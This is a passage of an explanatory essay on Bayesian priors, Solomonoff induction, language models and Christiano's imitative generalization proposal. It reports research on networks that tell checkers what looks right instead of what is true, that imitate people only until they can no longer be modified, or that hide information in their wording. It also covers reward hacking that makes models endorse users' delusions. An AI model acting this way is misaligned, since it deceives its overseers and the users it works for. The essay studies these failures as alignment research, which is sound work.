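Other researchers choose a prior for one kind of problem. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts missing values in one column of a table, such as whether each patient in a medical study recovered. Its designers trained it on about 100 million artificial tables, each generated from its own random network of causes and effects. Given a real table, TabPFN uses the complete rows as evidence to fill in the missing values without further training.

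On tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN was more accurate than the best earlier methods. In 2.8 seconds it beat a combination of them that had been tuned for four hours. Its prior suits small tables because causes with a few effects are common in real tables. The prior doesn't help with continuing a melody or proving a theorem.

Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did something similar for language, also in 2025. They started with a Bayesian model that prefers patterns built from a few operations, such as joining and repeating strings. They drew 25,000 artificial languages from its prior and trained a network to learn each one from a few examples. The network could then learn new artificial languages from about as little data as the Bayesian model needed, and it took minutes at most, while the Bayesian model could take days. They also trained the network on 8.6 million words of English speech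 addressed to children, a dataset too large for the Bayesian model to handle. The network learned somewhat more English grammar than an ordinary network did from the same data.

A forecaster with a narrow prior can learn from fewer examples because the prior gives more weight to each hypothesis it includes. Suppose the right hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−100) under a general prior and 2^(−10) under a specialised one. The regret bound then limits the general forecaster's excess loss to 100 bits and the specialised forecaster's to 10. The difference is negligible over a million observations, but over 50 it can determine whether the forecaster learns anything. If the specialised prior excludes the right hypothesis, however, no bound applies to the specialised forecaster.

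TabPFN and the language learner fit this account, but they do not measure the trade-off, because nobody has tested them on the same tasks as the networks trained on random programs. A specialised prior also does not have to look like its subject. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains a language model on artificial data that share some statistical properties with text but none of its words or grammar, and tests how well this training transfers to real language.

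### What it means to call a language model an approximation of Solomonoff induction

A language model is a network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Several researchers have called such models approximations of Solomonoff induction, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The most modest claim is that predicting well and compressing well are the same task, because a forecaster's probabilities also define a code. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, as a compressor. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16 per cent. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced the photographs to 59 per cent, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30 per cent.

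These figures don't include the size of the model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take about 140 gigabytes to store at two bytes each, and each test set was about one gigabyte. Solomonoff's prior gives less weight to longer programs, and the parameters count as part of the program, so by this standard Chinchilla is a terrible compressor of one gigabyte of photographs. It could still be a good compressor of a very large and varied collection of data.

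Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argued for a stronger claim in 2025, that the forecasts of language models approach those of the universal prior. They reported that further training helps more when it uses examples the model had predicted poorly, and interpreted this as a larger Bayesian update. But almost any learner gains more from examples it gets wrong, so the result is weak evidence for Solomonoff's prior in particular.

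Young objects that the comparison leaves out training. Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence and has no separate stage in which it learns from a collection of documents. One could join the documents into a single sequence, but their order might then add information, for instance if someone had sorted them. In 2024 Yu Zhao and colleagues found that language models learned better when the training method stopped them from using one document to predict the next. Young takes this as support for his own model, in which a collection of documents updates a prior over universal machines. The improvement may also just be because unrelated documents interfere with learning.

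### Program length and smooth models

Network parameters are continuous, while programs are strings of bits, so it is not obvious how the simplicity of a network relates to the simplicity of a program. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a connection for Bayesian models with continuous parameters.

Such a model assigns data a probability by averaging their probabilities under all its parameter settings, weighted by a prior. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that approximates this average for any number of observations. The program uses random bits to pick a region of the parameter space and generates the first observation from the setting at the region's centre. For later observations, it picks smaller and smaller regions within the first. The regions shrink fast enough that rounding to their centres changes the natural log of the t-th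 observation's probability by at most 1/t². These changes total at most π²/6, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of 5.2 of the model's.

The universal prior M dominates every program's distribution, including this one. If n independent observations come from a fixed source, and the model meets some technical conditions, it follows that

−ln M(data) ≤ n × L + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

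Here L is the average loss of the best parameter setting and λ is the learning coefficient, which acts as a count of the parameters that matter. The number m comes from the same geometry and usually contributes only a small correction. In the simplest models λ is half the number of parameters, so with 1,000 parameters λ is 500 and each doubling of the data adds about 500 bits to the bound. In neural networks many different settings can compute the same function, which can make λ much smaller. If λ is 50, each doubling adds only about 50 bits.

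If a model is simple in this geometric sense, the universal prior is guaranteed to do almost as well on the same data. The inequality holds in only one direction, because some unrelated program might predict the data far better. Troiani and Murfet's proof does not cover networks after ordinary training, which produces a single parameter setting instead of an average over all of them. The proof also assumes independent observations, and the words in a text are not independent.

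### Measuring the prior of a language model

Training in effect updates a language model on an enormous amount of text. The resulting posterior then serves as the model's prior when a user supplies new evidence.

Researchers can measure this prior with iterated learning, the technique used to measure people's expectations about films and pharaohs. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths applied it to GPT-4. The model's priors for everyday quantities, proportions and simple cause-and-effect problems broadly resembled people's. Zhu and Griffiths also applied the technique to questions whose answers nobody can yet check, such as when AI will surpass human abilities.

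As with people, iterated learning reveals a language model's prior only if the answers are random draws from the posterior. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and the chain may settle on something other than the prior. Wording the question differently might also reveal a different prior. A close match with people on baking times would not show that the model shares their priors on questions without feedback.

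Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, use a language model only to propose hypotheses, and give shorter ones more weight. They tested this on three Mini-ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured five-by-five grids and applying it to a new grid. GPT-4 proposed 6 or 20 rules for each puzzle. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying its simplicity, based on the length of its description, by the fraction of squares it got right in the examples. For comparison, they also averaged the same rules using a standard Bayesian method that ignores length.

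| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Squares right with the simplicity score | Squares right with standard averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns that shift up or down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Moving a shape to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns that shift up or down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

Each grid has 25 squares, so the two methods differ by four squares on the first puzzle and by one on the third, which is too little to favour either. The simplicity score also penalises length far less than Solomonoff's weights do. If the shortest rule has 20 word fragments and the longest has 40, a rule with 30 gets half the shortest rule's score. Under Solomonoff's weights it would get at most about a thousandth of the shortest rule's weight, assuming each fragment takes at least one bit. The two methods also measure fit differently, so even with more puzzles the test could not isolate the effect of preferring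 short rules. Barber and colleagues suggest that their method's less confident forecasts are better calibrated, but three puzzles are too few to establish this.

### Does one preference for simplicity serve most real data?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to rule out a learning method that is good at everything. For example, a learner might see a function's output, 0 or 1, on 64 of its 128 inputs and have to predict the rest. Of all the functions that fit what it has seen, exactly half output 1 on any given unseen input. Averaged over these functions, every prediction is therefore right half the time, and no learner does better than any other.

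The no-free-lunch theorems average a learner's performance over all functions, counting each equally. This is like assuming that all sequences of raven colours are equally probable, in which case a hundred black ravens would provide no evidence about the colour of the next. The theorems show that a learner needs some bias to do better than chance, and that a bias which helps on some functions must hurt on others, but they do not show that the functions people encounter are evenly distributed.

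Micah Goldblum, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues argued in 2024 that designers need not build a separate bias for each problem. Nearly all possible data sets are incompressible, but real ones usually contain a lot of structure. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models favour simple sequences of numbers even before training. Wilson (2025) recommends a "soft" bias, which allows very complex functions but favours simple ones that fit equally well. On this view, one flexible learner with such a bias can serve most real problems.

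Sterkenburg accepts that the match between networks and real data is interesting and may be important, but he objects to treating the networks' bias as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a particular compressor, and every forecaster favours simplicity according to some code. The guarantees of Solomonoff's prior do not carry over to a computable network, so they cannot explain why the network succeeds. He thinks researchers should instead find out which kinds of data this bias suits and which it does not.

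Goldblum and colleagues' claim that one bias works on most real data is compatible with Sterkenburg's claim that it is one bias among many. They differ on how much the word "simplicity" explains. Mingard and colleagues reply in part that other measures of complexity gave similar results, but measures can give similar values for most functions and still differ on important ones.

The parity function, which computes whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, has a very short program and a regular pattern of outputs, yet standard transformers have trouble learning it for long inputs. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers are biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one bit of the input changes, whereas parity's output changes every time. In this case at least, sensitivity to single-bit changes describes the bias better than program length does.

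More cases like this could help settle the matter. Researchers could choose several measures of simplicity in advance, find tasks on which the measures disagree, and see which one best predicts how many examples a network needs. If the same measure predicted best across many types of network and many fields, the case for one general preference would be much stronger. If the best measure changed with the network or the field, Sterkenburg's advice to study each bias separately would be better supported. The tasks would have to come from a source that neither side had selected, since people tend to collect data sets on which their methods already work.

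A second test would compare general networks with specialised ones, such as TabPFN, on the same real problems with increasing amounts of data. Goldblum and colleagues should expect the general network to catch up fairly soon. If it still lagged after thousands of examples in many fields, a soft preference for simplicity would not be enough to match specialised networks. Neither test would cover questions whose answers never appear in any data set, and two networks with equally good records can have very different priors on those questions.

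## Training a predictor on human judgements of plausibility

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposes using human judgement to guide how a network generalises from questions with known answers to questions without them. His method follows Bayes' rule in scoring possible explanations by their plausibility and their fit to the known answers, but it takes the plausibility from human ratings. He intended this to give a system a better prior from the start.

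His example is a planner who has a set D of forecasting questions from the last few years, with their answers, and wants to answer a set D* of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D*, so the network's inductive bias largely determines the new answers.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains why Christiano considers this a safety problem. A network could learn to report what is true or what will look right to the people checking it. Both policies score about equally well on questions that people can check. The second may be simpler, because it never requires information that people can't verify. A network biased towards simple functions might therefore learn it, and then give convincing answers to uncheckable questions whether or not they were true.

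### From known answers to unknown ones

If D and D* are both small, a person can study D and answer the new questions in D* herself. If only D* is large, people can answer a random sample of its questions, and a network can learn to imitate them and answer the rest. The difficult case is when D contains billions of examples. Nobody has time to study them all, so people need a summary of what can be learned from D.

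Christiano calls this summary Z. In the simplest version it is a few pages of text, containing forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. If D recorded the movements of the planets, Z might be the laws of physics. The method has four steps:

1. People rate how plausible various texts are without having seen D. A model learns to imitate these ratings, which gives Prior(Z).
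2. People look at one question x from D at a time, assume that a given Z is true, and say how likely each answer is. A model f learns to imitate them, so f(y | x, Z) is its estimate of the probability they would give to answer y.
3. A search program looks for the Z with the highest value of

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), over all pairs (x, y) in D

4. People use the winning text, Z*, to answer a random sample of D*. A network learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D*.

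Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation* (2021) gives a more detailed account, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. Few people could state the probability of a whole text, so she suggests asking them which of two texts is more plausible. They would also have to keep rating texts and answering questions throughout the search, because the models have to stay accurate for the texts the search reaches.

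The sum in step 3 is the logarithm of a prior times a likelihood. The search therefore looks for the Z with the highest posterior probability, as a person would judge it if she could update on all of D. But she only has to consider one text and one question at a time.

One commenter worried that f might itself store facts about the world, making Z mostly unnecessary. Christiano replied that this would not help f in training, because f is trained only to predict what a person would say given Z. The known answers in D can influence only the choice of Z. He also accepted a comparison with the universal prior in which the person corresponds to the programming language and Z to the program, so his proposal requires choosing people instead of a universal machine.

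### The husky on the grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs look like but not the names of all the breeds. In D, every husky happens to be on snow, while in D* some are on grass. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another gives the rule that a picture shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. Both fit D. A network may well learn the pixel rule and mislabel the huskies on grass, but a person would find the description of the dog far more plausible.

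Suppose D has 100 photographs, and for each one the question is whether the dog is a husky. People give the dog description a prior of about one in a thousand, or −10 in base-2 logarithms, and the pixel rule one in a billion, or −30. If a person using either text would give each right answer a probability of 90 per cent, both scores fall by 15.2 bits over the 100 photographs. The dog description therefore scores 20 bits higher, which is odds of about a million to one, and more photographs of the same kind would not change the difference.

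The fit may not be equal, however. White pixels are easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf, so a person following the pixel rule might give the right answers 99 per cent:

| Background text Z | log₂ Prior(Z) | Fit to 100 photographs | Total for 100 | Total for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a fluffy dog like a wolf" | −10 | −15.2 | −25.2 | −40.4 |
| "Many white pixels mean husky" | −30 | −1.4 | −31.4 | −32.9 |
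| The same dog description, plus "in the old photographs, huskies are always on snow" | −15 | −1.4 | −16.4 | −17.9 |

After 100 photographs, the dog description is favoured over the pixel rule by roughly 75 to 1. But the plausibility rating counts only once, while every photograph adds to the difference in fit, so the pixel rule is favoured after about 145 photographs. One photograph of a husky on grass would count against the pixel rule by 6.6 bits, but D doesn't contain any.

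The third text is better than both because it uses the snow to fit the old photographs but also notes that the snow is peculiar to them, so people won't rely on it for new ones. A good Z therefore has to explain the accidental patterns in D as well as the real ones. Raters can favour such a text only if the search finds it.

### What the network still decides

The network in step 4 still has an inductive bias. Two networks of different designs that learn from the same sample of human answers will almost certainly give different answers to some of the remaining questions. But the sample comes at random from D*, so people can measure how well the network imitates them. If its answers differ from theirs on 1 per cent of a further random sample, they will probably differ on about 1 per cent of the rest. People can't run this test on a network that has learned only from D, because they don't have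 the answers to D*.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) provides some evidence that drawing both sets of questions from the same pool matters. Language models trained to match the distribution of people's survey answers also matched it on new questions in the same domain. Whether this carried over to another topic depended on how closely related the two topics were (politics and trust in institutions, for example, are closely related). The training also had unexpected side effects, such as a loss of creative ability.

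A random sample reveals little about very rare failures. A commenter on Christiano's post imagines a network trained on N answers and then used for 10N more. If it gives a catastrophic answer with a probability of 1/(10N) each time, it has a 90 per cent chance of giving none during training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good quality only on average. He thought that some generalization of adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a network fail, would have to deal with the rare failures. He also expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to pictures altered to fool it.

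The questions a network is asked in use may also differ from its training sample, if only because they come later. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a network might learn to keep track of the date, or to recognise when people can no longer modify it. A network with aims of its own could imitate people only until then. In his review of the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah made the related point that an incentive to generalize as people do doesn't guarantee that the network will.

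Another commenter asked how a network whose own prior might be malign could learn a prior that people know to be safe. If a reasoner inside the network wanted to influence the forecasts, it would have the same motive to influence the ratings and the search for Z. Christiano's method gives such a reasoner less reason to win on accuracy, but it doesn't provide a way to detect one already there.

### A single best text

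*Notes on Learning the Prior* observes that the method, as usually described, picks one text and discards the others. Suppose text A has a posterior probability of 40 per cent and implies "yes", while texts B and C have 30 per cent each and imply "no". A Bayesian would give "no" a probability of 60 per cent, but a person who had only text A would answer "yes".

Christiano intended Z to express uncertainty. For example, Z might describe the number of people each patient infects as equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. The term log Prior(Z) then penalizes Z according to how far it departs from the person's original beliefs. If she had thought every value from 1 to 9 equally likely, the penalty for narrowing the range to one-eighth of its width would be 3 bits. This solves the problem in principle, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds that the more concrete descriptions of the method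 all seem to revert to using a single best guess.

### When Z is too long to read

A few pages cannot hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples, and someone who reads them won't forecast as well as a person who has practised on D for years. Christiano therefore considered making Z a library, or even a text of trillions of words that another model would produce on request. About a year later he had moved away from this idea and thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the network that people would otherwise have trained directly on D.

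Barnes describes one way to do this, in which Z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dogs' ears". People would rate the network and its notes together. If the part labelled "husky detector" responded to snow regardless of ears, tail or coat, they would find the label implausible. A person could use detectors for ears and tails without knowing how they worked, whereas written instructions for recognising a dog pixel by pixel would be far too long to use. Nobody knows whether people could understand the notes well enough to use everything a large network has learned.

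This version resembles the Microscope AI proposal, in which researchers train a network and then study what it has learned, without using it to act. Imitative generalization would search directly for something people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether this would in practice amount to the same work of interpreting networks.

If Z is too long for one person to judge alone, she needs help from a technique such as amplification or debate. In amplification, she divides a question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of a model trained to imitate her. In debate, two models argue for different answers and she decides which is more convincing. Christiano acknowledges that this is harder than the usual uses of both techniques, because they must also produce the right judgements of plausibility.

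Using a long Z is easier than rating its plausibility. A person with access to Wikipedia can answer a question by reading a few relevant articles, but to judge whether all of Wikipedia is true, she has to consider how its statements depend on one another. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of each of 1,000 statements. The probability that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99 per cent if they are either all true or all false.

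In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger asked whether a person could estimate the probability of a whole set of statements by judging a few at a time. This would be easy if each statement depended on only a few others. But a language model can turn a statement about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of tiny changes. Each statement in the series is closely related to many of its neighbours, and there is no natural way to divide them into independent groups.

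Irving considered assuming that the probabilities of all small groups of claims determine the probability of the whole set. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this is not literally true. The claims "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. Replacing "1 or 4" with "2 or 3" leaves the probabilities of single claims and pairs unchanged, but all three can no longer be true together. A dishonest debater could therefore cite accurate judgements about pairs to support a set of claims that cannot all be true.

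Irving and Shah hoped to find out when such arguments fail and to leave a margin for error. One could instead show that every misleading argument of this kind has a short rebuttal. *Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves both problems open, and its author is unsure whether to continue with them or work on interpreting networks instead.

### Whose judgement to use

Even a predictor that imitated human judgement perfectly would reproduce human mistakes. If D contained little evidence about a question, a mistake like the students' overestimate of pharaohs' reigns would remain uncorrected in the answer.

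People also disagree about plausibility. If two groups' ratings of a pair of background texts differed by a factor of 200, as the final odds did in the debate on AI risk, D would have to favour one text by 7.6 bits to make up the difference. With less evidence, systems trained on the two groups' ratings could choose different Zs.

Using human ratings is still easier to defend than leaving the choice to a network's inductive bias. People can give reasons for their ratings, and others can challenge those reasons. People can also use knowledge that the photographs don't contain, such as what they know about animals when they judge that snow has nothing to do with being a husky. This advantage should be largest when the new questions resemble things people understand, and it may disappear in a subject such as the origin of life.

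### Later research

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full test of imitative generalization. Barnes called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm. She later said in an interview that she and her colleagues did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", though she thought the direction was right.

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then looked for other ways to make a network report the information it holds. Its *ELK prize results* describes a contest it ran in early 2022. In the contest's main example, a camera films a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the picture. A network that predicts what the camera will show might hold the information that the diamond is gone. A second network, the reporter, answers questions about what the first one holds. It could accurately report that information, or it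 could say what a person watching the video would believe. The two policies differ only when the video misleads people, and nobody can supply training answers for those cases.

The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers helped another AI, on the theory that honest answers contain more useful information. The organisers replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions on which people had no opinion. They described a counterexample to each main family of proposals, though some of these counterexamples relied on pessimistic assumptions. The contest tested arguments rather than running experiments, but it suggests there is no easy substitute for human judgement of what a network has learned.

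Researchers have tested several parts of Christiano's method separately. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) fits a prior over hypotheses written in ordinary language to human judgements, so that a model generalizes more like people do. The method infers the prior from people's other judgements, so they don't have to rate or write any hypotheses. *Understanding Prompt Engineering Does Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (2023) instead uses a language model's own probabilities as a prior over prompts, the written instructions given to a model. The resulting guarantee on an image classifier's error rate was often within a few percentage points of the actual rate. Such guarantees would not cover huskies on grass, because they assume that new pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

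Searching for a good text has also become more practical. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) had a language model write and revise hypotheses about data. When it kept only one hypothesis at a time, the results were erratic, with errors ranging from 1.08 to 48.30 across 15 runs of a simple line-fitting task. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept several hypotheses at once and gave more weight to those that fitted the data. On a puzzle whose hidden rule was whether a number's digits add up to an even sum, this method was right every time, while an unweighted vote among five separate runs was right 67 per cent of the time.

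However, their method omits the part of the objective that matters most to Christiano. It accepts or rejects a revision only by how well it fits the data, because Zhang and colleagues could not calculate the prior probability of a text. The language model's tendencies influence which hypotheses it proposes, but nobody rates how plausible those hypotheses are. With the husky photographs, such a search could easily settle on the pixel rule.

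Some searches also produce text that nobody could rate. *BayesPrompt* (2026) compares methods for finding a prompt that leads to a given answer. Random sampling guided by probabilities produced readable questions, which a language model rated as more plausible than those found by optimising the prompt directly.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) reports the experiment closest to the whole idea. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model by reward, stores what the model learns in its parameters. Biddulph and colleagues instead kept the parameters fixed and had a second model rewrite the first model's instructions, using examples of the first model's work and the rewards it had received. They deliberately used rewards that the model could exploit. In one setting, it got higher rewards for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users while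 correcting skeptical ones.

New instructions that often led the model to exploit the rewards usually described the trick in plain English. Removing those passages reduced the behaviour and improved performance on the real goal. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Removal also sometimes left behind instructions that encouraged the behaviour, such as one to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", which still tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

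In June 2026 a commenter on Biddulph and colleagues' post noted "big similarities to imitative generalization" and said they knew of no experiments on that method. The instructions play the role of Z, but the researchers selected them by reward alone and then used a language model to remove the bad ones. In Christiano's method, human ratings would guide the search from the start.

A full test could use questions whose answers the researchers know but hide from all participants. D* would differ from D in some systematic way, such as having grass where D has snow. The test would compare a network trained directly on D, a Z chosen only for its fit to D, and a Z chosen for both its fit and its human ratings. If the ratings made predictions of the hidden answers more accurate across many differences between D and D*, that would be good evidence for the method on questions people can eventually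 check. Using it on questions nobody can ever check would still require assuming that human judgement is as reliable there.
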